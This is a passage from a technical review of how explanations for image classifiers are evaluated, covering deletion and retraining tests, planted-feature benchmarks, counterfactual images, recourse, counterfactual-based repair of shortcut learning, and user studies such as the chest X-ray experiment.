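| Insertion, RISE | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Overlap with the defect, Grad-CAM | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Overlap with the defect, RISE | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The pattern reversed on the fourth network, a small vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, where RISE did better on deletion, scoring 0.66 against 0.77 for the network's attention maps. The attention maps still overlapped the defects best. Similarly, RISE marked the defects better than Grad-CAM on all three networks in the table but did worse on deletion. A network need not rely on the whole defect, so overlap measures plausibility as much as faithfulness. The scores come from a single random seed, and the differences in overlap are small.

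### Retraining, better fills and other replies

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels, say 30 per cent, from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from damaged images, a fall in accuracy must come from lost information.

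For ROAR, Hooker and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 networks on three datasets of photographs. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Two methods that average squared or centred gradients over noisy copies of the image did much better. LIME was too slow to include because ROAR needs an explanation for every training image.

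ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that needed explaining. Suppose a bicycle classifier uses only the front wheel, and a faithful map marks it. After the tester removes the front wheel from every image, the new network learns to use the back wheel and is just as accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) pointed out another source of error. The outline of the removed region can itself reveal the class, and a retrained network can learn to use it.

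A second reply keeps the network and improves the fill. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two meanings of removing a feature. If $S$ is the set of visible pixels, the score without the others can be

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}})\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

One method of removing pixels replaces them with reference values, regardless of the visible ones. Another averages over realistic images that agree with the visible pixels, so it stays on the data manifold. The two methods are equal only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

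Realistic fills, however, can restore the feature the tester meant to remove. When the back wheel and frame of a bicycle are in view, almost every realistic completion has a front wheel. The score then stays near 0.9 when the tester hides the front wheel, so the wheel appears not to matter even though the classifier needs it. Picard and colleagues tested several fills, including a generative one, and none both removed the information and kept the image close to the data. They propose a fill optimised for each network so that the features in its second-to-last layer are all zero. This fill improves the trade-off but does not eliminate it.

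Lindl and colleagues avoided fill in their test of explanation quality by cropping. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains everything above a threshold in the heatmap, enlarge it to full size and run the classifier on it. If the rectangle covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the class has probability $p$ on the crop, the score is

$$s = \log\big(\max(a,\, 0.05)\big) - \log p$$

and the best threshold counts. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gives a low score. On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME averaged −1.63, and LILI, their version with generated fill, averaged −1.82 at its best setting. This corresponds to a ratio of area to probability about 17 per cent lower. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4 with LIME. Cropping also has a bias: two important regions in opposite corners force a rectangle that covers the whole image.

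A third option is to include images with deleted patches in the network's training, so that masked test images resemble its training data. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) did this in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* and then compared 23 attribution methods. As with ROAR, however, the results apply to a specially trained network.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a weaker requirement than faithfulness. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the original, the map must reflect the image rather than what the network learned, much as an edge detector's output does. In a companion test, they trained a network on random labels.

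The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps still showed the object's outlines after the weights were randomized. People had found these maps convincing because they look crisp.

A method that reads only the classifier's outputs passes this check easily, because random weights change those outputs. LIME's coefficients, for example, change even if they were wrong to begin with. A method that returned random noise would also pass, since no two of its maps are alike. The check can therefore rule out a method but cannot rank those that pass. Møller and colleagues report that their explainer passes, which excludes one kind of failure, but other tests are needed to assess its faithfulness.

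### Planting the answer

Removal tests have to estimate which pixels the classifier uses. Some researchers instead build the data so that they know.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) changed both the labels and the images of existing datasets. In the simplest version, a coin flip assigns each photograph to one of two classes, and every photograph in one class receives a mark such as a watermark. The original content no longer predicts the class, so a classifier that ignores the mark should be right about half the time. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on new images must be using the mark, and a faithful attribution should put most of its weight there.

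Zhou and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, among which they included LIME and SHAP, and to two kinds of explanation for text. They found deficiencies in all three groups and recommended that new methods pass such a test before deployment. High accuracy proves that the network uses the mark, but not that it uses every pixel of it, so a map that highlights only one corner of a watermark may be correct.

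FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), removes whole parts instead of pixels. It is a set of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes that differ in their beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. The program that draws them can redraw any bird without its beak, changing nothing else and leaving no black patch or outline. The network is trained on birds with missing parts as well as whole ones, so the altered images resemble its training data. The drop in score when a part is removed gives the part's true importance, which the test compares with the importance the explanation assigns to it.

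Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, including LIME, RISE, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. They report separate scores for whether an explanation covers all the parts that matter, ranks them correctly and distinguishes between classes. The combinations had different strengths, so the benchmark does not produce a single ranking of surrogates and saliency methods. It measures the true importance of each part by removing one part at a time. If a classifier needs only one of a bicycle's two wheels, removing either wheel alone would change nothing, so each would get an importance of 0 even though the classifier needs at least one of them.

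In both designs the tester knows where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on photographs of dogs and on medical X-rays that contained a shortcut, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and asked whether the explanations would alert someone who did not suspect it. One measure compares how two networks' explanations look on the same ordinary images, where one network was trained with the shortcut and one trained without it. If the explanations look alike, they would not prompt a user to investigate.

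The methods tested were ineffective at revealing an unknown shortcut, especially the blurred background, which has no distinct location for a heatmap to mark. The feature attributions also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the network did not use. Users therefore cannot rely on these maps either to confirm that the network uses a tag or to rule out a shortcut. The study concentrated on gradient-based maps, so it provides little direct evidence about LIME, although LIME faces the same difficulty with blur because no superpixel contains it.

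Later work has made planted features part of ordinary benchmarks. Dembinsky and colleagues' coloured squares, from 2026, are one example. Another is the grid test in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, which places images of different classes side by side and measures how much of the attribution for one class falls in the right cell. The plain gradient did about as well as chance on this test, so its steep deletion curve alone would have been misleading.

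Of these tests, planting features gives the clearest results, but the networks tested have learned unusually simple rules. A watermark that alone determines the class is easier to find than a texture that contributes a little to many decisions, so failing to find a planted feature is stronger evidence against an explanation method than finding it is evidence for the method.

### Why counterfactual images need another test

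Computing a deletion curve requires an order in which to remove pixels, and a counterfactual image does not come with one. Pixels can be ranked by how much they differ between the original and the counterfactual, but the size of a change in brightness does not measure importance. If a counterfactual turns dark hair blond and slightly lifts the corners of the mouth, the hair pixels rank highest even when the classifier responds only to the mouth.

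Converting a counterfactual to a heatmap also discards the explanation's content. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro". A full-colour counterfactual shows that the sepia tone matters, but the difference between the two images is spread over every part of the photograph, so ranking pixels by it is close to meaningless. The deletion test would then replace those pixels with black, which is not the change made in the counterfactual. A poor deletion score here would reflect the conversion to a heatmap.

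Flip rates do not solve the problem from the other side. Imagine a method that answers every request with a real photograph of the target class. If the classifier recognises 95 per cent of such photographs, the flip rate is 95 per cent, slightly above GANterfactual's, and the photographs explain nothing about the original decision. Requiring the result to be close to the original excludes this trick but admits adversarial examples. Requiring it to be realistic as well still admits edits in which one change flips the decision and others come along because the generator has learned to combine them. (Checking whether the edit also convinces a second network excludes some adversarial examples, but not these extra changes.)

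A person can use either a heatmap or a counterfactual to predict what a classifier will do with an edited image, so the accuracy of those predictions can test both, unlike flip rates, which heatmaps lack, or deletion curves, which counterfactuals lack. For example, LIME gives each wheel 0.45 for both of the bicycle classifiers. To predict whether each classifier will keep its decision when one wheel is removed, someone following the advice of LIME's developers subtracts 0.45 from 0.9, gets 0.45 and predicts that neither will. This is right for the classifier that needs both wheels but wrong for the one that needs only one.

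For the second classifier, an irreducible counterfactual removes both wheels. Irreducibility implies that removing only one would leave the answer at "yes", which is correct for either wheel. For the first classifier, a counterfactual that removes the front wheel shows the effect of removing that wheel, but not the effect of removing the back one. LIME thus predicts both cases correctly for the first classifier and neither for the second, while the counterfactual predicts one case correctly for the first and both for the second.

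Such a test would need images whose parts a program can change one at a time, as in FunnyBirds, and a network trained on the altered versions. The edits would have to be fixed before any explanation is computed, because the choice of edits can decide the outcome. Removing parts suits attributions, while changing a colour or shape suits counterfactuals. The test would also need a rule for questions that an explanation leaves open, the same number of classifier runs for each method, and simple baselines such as a random heatmap, an adversarial example and a real photograph of the target class. FunnyBirds already translates different kinds of explanation into the importance of parts. Extending it to counterfactual images would mean recording which parts an edit changed, then undoing those changes one by one to find which ones the decision depended on.

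## Acting on a counterfactual: personal recourse and model repair

A counterfactual image is useful only to someone who can make the change it shows or learn something from it. The person in the picture may want a different decision, and the developer may want a classifier that stops relying on a shortcut. Several controlled experiments address the developer's goal, while work on the depicted person's goal consists mostly of argument, plus two informal tests.

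### What the person depicted can do

Recourse is an action that a person affected by a decision can take to get a different one. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help such people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time. Their main example is a refused loan applicant who learns what income would have been enough, with all other variables held constant.

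An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail another. For one law student in their data, the model would have predicted an average grade if the student's entrance exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and their race "white" instead of "black". The student cannot act on that, but it is a strong reason to contest the prediction. In another example, a network that predicts diabetes risk would give one woman a score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. She cannot set her insulin level directly, so she would need to know which diet or drug would bring it there, and whether that would change her risk of diabetes as well as her score.

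The advice also stops being valid if the model changes before the person applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an institution could commit by contract to the better outcome for anyone who meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period.

### Why a changed input is not an action

*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) raised a causal objection to advice based on counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes a changed input but not the action a person would take to change it, and that action may have other effects.

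Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income, in thousands of pounds, to twice the number of years in the current job, and lends if the total is at least 55. An applicant with an income of 30 and five years in her job scores 40. The counterfactual is an income of 45, which would bring her to 55. She changes career to earn that much, but her years in the job fall to zero, so she scores 45 and the bank refuses her again. The counterfactual was correct about the bank's formula, but it was bad advice because it ignored how raising her income could reduce her years in the job.

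Wachter and colleagues conceded the point, using the same case of an income that rises through a change of career. They had deliberately left out causal models because such models are hard to build and to explain to a lay person. They also argued that someone checking a file for errors does not need a causal model. This is reasonable for contesting a decision, since correcting a mistyped income leaves the other entries unchanged, but it does not help someone who is planning what to do next.

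The gap between input and action is wider for images, because pixels record the effects of things in the world. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) illustrates this with a causal diagram in which a person's age affects whether they have grey hair, and their hair affects the photograph. An image of the same person when older should therefore show greyer hair, but changing the hair colour, for example with dye, does not change the person's age.

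Their method generates images that respect such a diagram:

$$x_c = G\big(E(x, a),\, a_c\big)$$

The encoder $E$ takes the photograph $x$ and its list of attributes $a$, and produces a code for everything the attributes leave out. The user then changes one attribute, and the causal model recalculates the attributes that depend on it, giving the new list $a_c$. The generator $G$ turns the code and the new attributes into an image. Dash and colleagues point out that this is a different sense of "counterfactual" from Wachter's. The image shows how the photograph would have looked if a fact about the person had been different, whether or not the classifier's decision changes.

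The method needs a causal diagram, which Dash and colleagues assume to be known, and equations for its arrows, which they estimate from data. Even a great deal of data may not determine these equations, because two causal models can make the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different predictions about what would have happened in a particular case.

The chest X-rays in GANterfactual illustrate why recourse needs a causal model. Pneumonia causes an opacity in the lungs, which appears in the X-ray and affects the classifier's output. The counterfactual removes the opacity from the image and the output changes to "healthy", but the patient still has pneumonia. Successful treatment would also clear the opacity from the next X-ray, but the counterfactual does not indicate which treatment would work.

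Recourse makes more sense when the classifier is meant to judge the picture itself. Jeanneret and colleagues imagine a photo booth that rejects a client's ID photographs, where a counterfactual could show the client what to fix. If the edit closes an open mouth, the client can close theirs and take a new photograph that meets the rules. But the client has nothing to fix, and good reason to complain, if the edit lightens their skin. Dash and colleagues found a similar bias with respect to pale skin, but none with respect to wearing a necklace, in a classifier that predicted whether a face was "attractive".

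### Frowning to look older

Jeanneret and colleagues also tested a counterfactual change on a real face. In images that ACE had generated for a classifier of celebrity photographs, they noticed that many changes from "young" to "old" involved a frown. They photographed one person without a frown and then with one, keeping the scene the same, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old.

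In a second test, on smiling, the counterfactuals suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with a smile. It did classify an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence.

These tests show that a counterfactual can lead to a correct prediction about a new photograph. The classifier also responded to a real frown, so the generated one was not just an artefact of the diffusion model. A flip rate cannot establish this because it only covers generated images.

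They do not show how often this works. If frowning changed the answer for only 1 person in 20, a single trial would have a 5 per cent chance of success. The paper also describes no control photographs. Someone whose score is close to the threshold might cross it after any change of expression, or between two neutral pictures. A stronger test would use photographs of several dozen people with a neutral face, a frown and some other expression, with the hypothesis fixed before the pictures are taken.

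The frown raised the predicted age without changing the person's actual age. A teenager could frown during an automated age check and be wrongly classified as older, so the finding is mainly useful to whoever maintains the classifier.

### Counterfactuals as an audit

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use medical counterfactuals only to inspect the model. Their edits go from "healthy" to "diseased", so they would not serve as advice to patients. The edited images do not have to be clinically plausible. If a small change that is not a sign of disease changes the classifier's output to "tumour", the method has found a fault in the classifier.

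The method uses no generator, so a generator's biases cannot affect the result. It starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased. For that second scan, the method has already computed a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to output "diseased" when a fill value hides the rest. It then gradually shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values, running the classifier after each step. If the label never changes, it tries a larger patch. A clinician can choose the patch's location to test whether altering one anatomical structure is enough to change the label.

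Of 560 brain scans that the classifier had labelled healthy, 85 per cent changed class within a perceptual distance of 0.25 from the original. Of 277 skin lesion images, 67 per cent did so within 0.48. GANterfactual changed the classification of most of the brain scans, but its images were much further from the originals and unusually similar to one another. Kelly and colleagues suspect that it learned one simple transformation and applied it to every scan.

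The comparison favors small edits, which their method is designed to produce. A faint patch could also work for the same reason as an adversarial example, in which case it would reveal a weakness without showing clinicians which sign of disease the classifier relies on. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work whether clinicians find the images useful.

### From a false counterfactual to a training image

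A developer who finds a fault in a model can try to repair it. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of edit. A true counterfactual changes the model's decision by altering a feature that defines the class, such as the mouth when the task is to recognise smiles, while a false counterfactual does so by altering something irrelevant.

False counterfactuals can serve as training images. Suppose a watermark-like copyright tag appears mostly on smiling faces, and the classifier has learned to use it. The counterfactual for a serious face adds the tag, and the classifier now classifies the face as "smiling". A person sees that the mouth has not changed and labels the image "not smiling". With enough such images in the training data, the tag no longer predicts the class.

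Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, turns this into a loop:

1. Generate counterfactuals for the training images.
2. Let a teacher, who may be a person or a program, decide whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

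The loop depends on counterfactuals that expose the shortcut. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) for this purpose in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They argue that earlier methods focus too narrowly on realistic images and small changes, and that an explanation should also be faithful, easy to understand and complete enough to act on.

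SCE combines four mechanisms. Like ACE, it passes the image through a diffusion model so that the search stays near realistic images. Even among realistic images, a classifier's output can have small local dips where a search can end, so SCE takes its gradients from a smoother copy of the classifier. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues make this copy by distillation, training a second network to imitate the first. They use blended and adversarially altered images for the training and give the second network smoother activation functions. The search stops only when the original classifier changes its decision.

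The third mechanism confines the edit to a few features. SCE restores the unchanged parts of the image after every step, whereas ACE does so only once, at the end. The fourth is a lock that stops a new counterfactual from repeating an earlier one. In the SCE paper's example, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If one counterfactual has removed the bow tie, the lock prevents the next one from editing it, so the next one has to remove something else, such as the hat. In practice, SCE found only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image.

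### How the study scored them

The study reports the flip rate, but also uses a second network to check for adversarial examples, as Bender and Morik do. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues distil another copy of the classifier from a different random start and count how many of the successful edits also change the copy's decision:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{edits that change both decisions}}{\text{edits that change the original classifier's decision}}$$

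Another measure, the dominant rate, compares how often the edits change the feature the classifier mainly uses with how often that feature actually dominates.

For sparsity and diversity, the study describes each image by a list of attributes. For faces, these are the scores that a separate network gives to 40 features such as hair colour and make-up. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes between the original and the counterfactual, then

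$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

where the average leaves out the largest change. Suppose an edit changes the smile score by 0.8 and three other scores by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average of the other three is 0.133, so the sparsity is $1 - 0.133/0.8 = 0.83$. Diversity compares two counterfactuals for the same image. It is 0 if both change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 if one changes only the smile and the other only the make-up.

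Finally, the study runs the repair loop and measures the gain, the share of the classifier's errors that repair removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

Raising accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent gives a gain of 50 per cent. In the test images, the shortcut is not linked to the class, so a classifier cannot score well by relying on it. The teacher is a simulated user who knows the right answer for every image.

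### Flip rate and repair

The table shows the results, in percentages, for a ResNet-18 classifier on smiling faces with a planted copyright tag. The third column is the flip rate times the transfer rate, which gives the share of all attempts that changed both networks' decisions.

| Method | Flip rate | Flips that transfer | Attempts that flip and transfer | Sparsity | Diversity | Errors removed by repair |
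|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 7.85 | 0.1 | 8.25 |
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 69.6 |

Among the three older methods, the higher a method's flip rate, the less useful it was for repair. DiME changed 88.5 per cent of decisions, but only 12.4 per cent of those changes transferred to the second network, and repair with its images reduced errors by only 3.0 per cent. ACE changed far fewer decisions, but repair with its images reduced errors by more than ten times as much.

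The advantage of SCE varies with the task. On ordinary photographs of smiling and serious faces, without a planted tag, ACE's edits flipped the classifier's prediction and transferred in 97 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 per cent for SCE. The next table gives the gain for the four settings with a known shortcut.

| Task and classifier | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 3.0 | 8.25 | 37.8 | 69.6 |
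| Copyright tag, vision transformer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Brightness of a square, ResNet-18 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 0.0 | 93.4 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 7.0 | 22.0 |

Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of tissue, used here to train a classifier to recognise cancer. In this experiment, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so the classifier could rely on differences between the hospitals. This is the most realistic of the four settings and the one where SCE helped least, with 78 per cent of the errors remaining. A negative gain means that the "repaired" classifier made more errors than before.

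On the artificial squares, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues also switched off one mechanism at a time. Without the smoother copy, SCE changed only 2 per cent of decisions and repair produced no gain. Without the diffusion model, the gain fell from 93.4 to 32.8 per cent. Without the lock, diversity fell from 95.5 to 7.4, but the gain fell only to 89.9 per cent. Diversity may matter more when a classifier relies on several shortcuts, which this dataset was not designed to test.

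Bender, Herrmann and colleagues were testing their own method, and their transfer check may favour it. SCE searches for edits using one distilled copy of the classifier and the check uses another, so its edits may transfer more easily than edits found on the original classifier alone. In a later comparison by Bender and Morik, on a similar task with squares, a second network confirmed only 36 per cent of SCE's attempts, compared with about 96 per cent in the earlier study.

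The simulated user is also a limitation. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues chose one because it makes the experiment reproducible and prevents an explanation from scoring well merely by matching what people expect. But this user never overlooks a faint change or mistakes an odd-looking smile for a serious face. The gain measures how much useful information the images contain, and a person might extract less of it.

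### Is it better than repair based on attributions?

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) compared CFKD, using images from SCE, with other ways of repairing a classifier. A model that relies on a shortcut is often called a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its audience.

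Two of the competing methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, come from research on attributions. In their usual form, both use attribution maps to help identify a shortcut and find the direction in the network's internal features that represents it. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. GroupDRO trains the classifier to do better on the group of images where it does worst, and DFR retrains only the last layer, giving rare groups more weight. DiffAug adds images from a diffusion model but doesn't target the classifier's weaknesses.

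The study measures average group accuracy. It divides the test images into four groups, each class with and without the shortcut, and averages the four accuracies. A classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50 per cent.

| Dataset | No repair | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
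| Copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD beats both attribution-based methods on four of the five datasets. On Camelyon17, RR-ClArC wins with 81.3 against 78.7 per cent, which corresponds to removing 58 and 52 per cent of the errors. (CFKD does better here than the 22.0 per cent in the earlier study, probably because the hospital no longer predicts the class perfectly.)

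Bender, Delzer and colleagues gave the rival methods perfect labels marking the images that contained the shortcut, so P-ClArC and RR-ClArC did not have to find it with attribution maps. The experiment therefore compares ways of removing a known shortcut and is only a limited test of counterfactuals against attributions. It cannot show whether a developer would notice an unknown shortcut sooner from a heatmap or from a counterfactual.

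Bender, Delzer and colleagues say that the perfect labels put CFKD at a disadvantage. But in these experiments CFKD also had privileged help from its teacher, a second network trained on data from which they had removed the artificial link between shortcut and class. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on them directly.

A further experiment on the squares compared other teachers, using a weaker shortcut. A human teacher improved the classifier, as did a program given the location of the relevant part of each image, though the oracle network did best. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the improvement comes from the teacher's judgments rather than from the extra images alone.

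### A shortcut that no heatmap can mark

The best case for counterfactuals comes from the follicle dataset, a set of microscope images of rat ovaries from a real toxicity test. The task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones, which biologists do by looking at the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are also usually larger, and size alone is enough to classify 82 per cent of the 1,507 images correctly.

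A heatmap that highlights the follicle looks the same whether the classifier uses the follicle's size or its cell layers. Bender, Delzer and colleagues note that attributions can miss changes in scale, position and colour, as well as the absence of a feature. Their counterfactuals for the original classifier changed the follicle's size. After repair, the counterfactuals changed the cells instead, and average group accuracy rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent. RR-ClArC reached 79.8 per cent, but only after someone had identified the images in which follicle size broke the usual pattern.

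The effect of the counterfactual method on repair depends on the task. On the copyright tag, CFKD reached 79.4 per cent with ACE and 79.6 with SCE, although ACE had done much worse on a similar task in the earlier study. On the squares and on Camelyon17, ACE's images brought no improvement. DiME and FastDiME made the Camelyon17 classifier worse, lowering its score from 55.3 per cent to 48.4 and 50.8 respectively.

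Large pretrained models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 experiment with UNI, a model pretrained on tissue images. A linear classifier trained on UNI's features scored 70.6 per cent before repair, 73.6 with DFR and 75.2 with CFKD. The gain from counterfactuals was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.4 for the network trained from scratch. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes editing the representations of such pretrained models directly, without a particular classifier to explain. A developer could then look for possible shortcuts before training a classifier on those representations.

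## Experiments with people who use the explanations

A program judged the counterfactuals in most of the repair experiments, but only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps its users. Participants have predicted a classifier's answers, named the features it uses, decided whether an answer is right, or learned the classifier's task themselves, and an explanation that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another.

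The experiments described here date from 2016 to 2023. None used counterfactual images from a diffusion model, so the results may not apply to these newer methods.

### Predicting a classifier's answers on chest X-rays

Mertes and colleagues compared counterfactual images with LIME and a saliency method. They recruited 122 people online and analysed the data of 118, of whom only 8 reported any experience in health care. Each participant worked with one of three kinds of explanation of the pneumonia classifier: GANterfactual's counterfactual images, LRP saliency maps, or the five most important superpixels according to LIME.

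All participants saw the same 12 X-rays. The classifier was wrong on six of them, so a participant who diagnosed every patient correctly and assumed the classifier would agree would have predicted only six of its answers correctly. A slider faded the original X-ray into the counterfactual, or into a copy with the heatmap on top. Participants gave their own diagnosis, then predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned what it was. The diagnosis was a separate step because people in a pilot study had tended to project their own reasoning onto the classifier.

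The table shows the advantage of counterfactuals as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Correct descriptions of what the classifier uses | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 0.70 | 0.64 |
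| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |
| Confidence in one's own predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Belief that one could detect pneumonia with such explanations | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Feeling relaxed | 0.96 | Not significant |
| Feeling less angry | 0.83 | Not significant |

Mertes and colleagues found a very large effect (d = 1.5). If the scores are normally distributed, the average participant with counterfactuals did better than about 93 per cent of those with a heatmap. Participants with counterfactuals were also more confident, but only about the predictions they got right.

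LIME's users trusted the classifier about as much as the users of counterfactuals did, although they predicted its answers much less well. Mertes and colleagues suspect that this trust was not justified. The paper gives a p-value of 0.07 for the difference in trust, which looks like a near miss, but the test statistic printed beside it (t = −0.29) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.77. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were in fact equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

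### The counterfactual can give the answer away

The large effect on prediction may arise because a counterfactual image shows the class that the classifier did not assign. If the lungs become cloudier as the participant moves the slider, the classifier must have labeled the X-ray "healthy", and if they become clearer, it must have labeled it "pneumonia". Anyone can apply this rule without knowing which parts of the image the classifier relies on or how much opacity it takes to change the decision. Participants also saw the right answer after every X-ray, so they could have learned the rule within a few images even if they had missed it in the tutorial.

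An unfaithful method could do well on the same test. Suppose participants saw translations from an ordinary CycleGAN, trained without the classifier, and the experimenters chose the direction of each translation according to the classifier's answer. Cloudier lungs would still mean that the classifier had answered "healthy", so participants could infer the answer wherever the change was visible. They could do this even though most of the ordinary CycleGAN's translations did not change the classifier's decision.

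The heatmaps did not help in this way. Mertes and colleagues hid the negative values of the LIME and LRP maps, which had confused people in the pilot. They point out that opacity and its absence occur in the same parts of the lungs, so a map highlights much the same places whatever the classifier predicts. A map with evidence for pneumonia in one colour and evidence against it in another might also have revealed the prediction.

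The written descriptions are better evidence that participants learned something about the classifier, because knowing its answers is not enough to score well on them. After the last X-ray, participants wrote what they thought the classifier relies on. Annotators gave one point for mentioning opacity as a sign of pneumonia, one for clarity as a sign of health, and half a point for mentioning contrast. Counterfactuals still had an advantage, but it was only about half as large. Heatmap users often named organs or regions instead, such as the spine, the heart or the abdomen.

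Even this result may depend on the task. Mertes and colleagues chose a disease that appears as a change in texture, and they expect counterfactuals to have the greatest advantage in such cases. They did not test a classifier that depends on whether an object is present or where it is. Experts might also find the generator's deliberately strong edits unhelpful.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether counterfactuals improved people's predictions or heatmaps made them worse.

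Another comparison that favours counterfactuals provides much weaker evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews a test of CoCoX, which explains a decision by highlighting the features that separate two classes. CoCoX came first, and two other counterfactual methods, one of them the region-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues, took the next two places, ahead of LIME and Grad-CAM. However, the experiment divided 20 experts and 60 non-experts among ten conditions, so each condition had only two experts, who judged five images each, and six non-experts. Delaney and colleagues add that the training phase asked everyone to name a counterfactual class, which probably put the non-counterfactual methods at a disadvantage.

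### Finding out which features a network uses

Sixt and colleagues avoided giving the answer away by asking about the network's features instead of its decisions. Their participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

The images show two kinds of artificial animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky's legs point inwards and a Stretchy's point outwards. The position of the legs is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and animals between 0.48 and 0.52 are equally likely to be either kind. Within this range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps the network classify them. The shape of the blocks also varies with the class, but only where the legs already determine it. The background and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

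A trained network may not use every feature that could help it, so Sixt and colleagues tested what theirs had learned by redrawing images with one attribute changed and recording how the output responded. The first two columns of numbers in the table show how often the decision changed and how much of the change in the logit is explained by a linear fit to the attribute's values ($R^2$). The other columns show the percentage of participants who judged the attribute correctly.

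| Attribute | Decisions changed | $R^2$ | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
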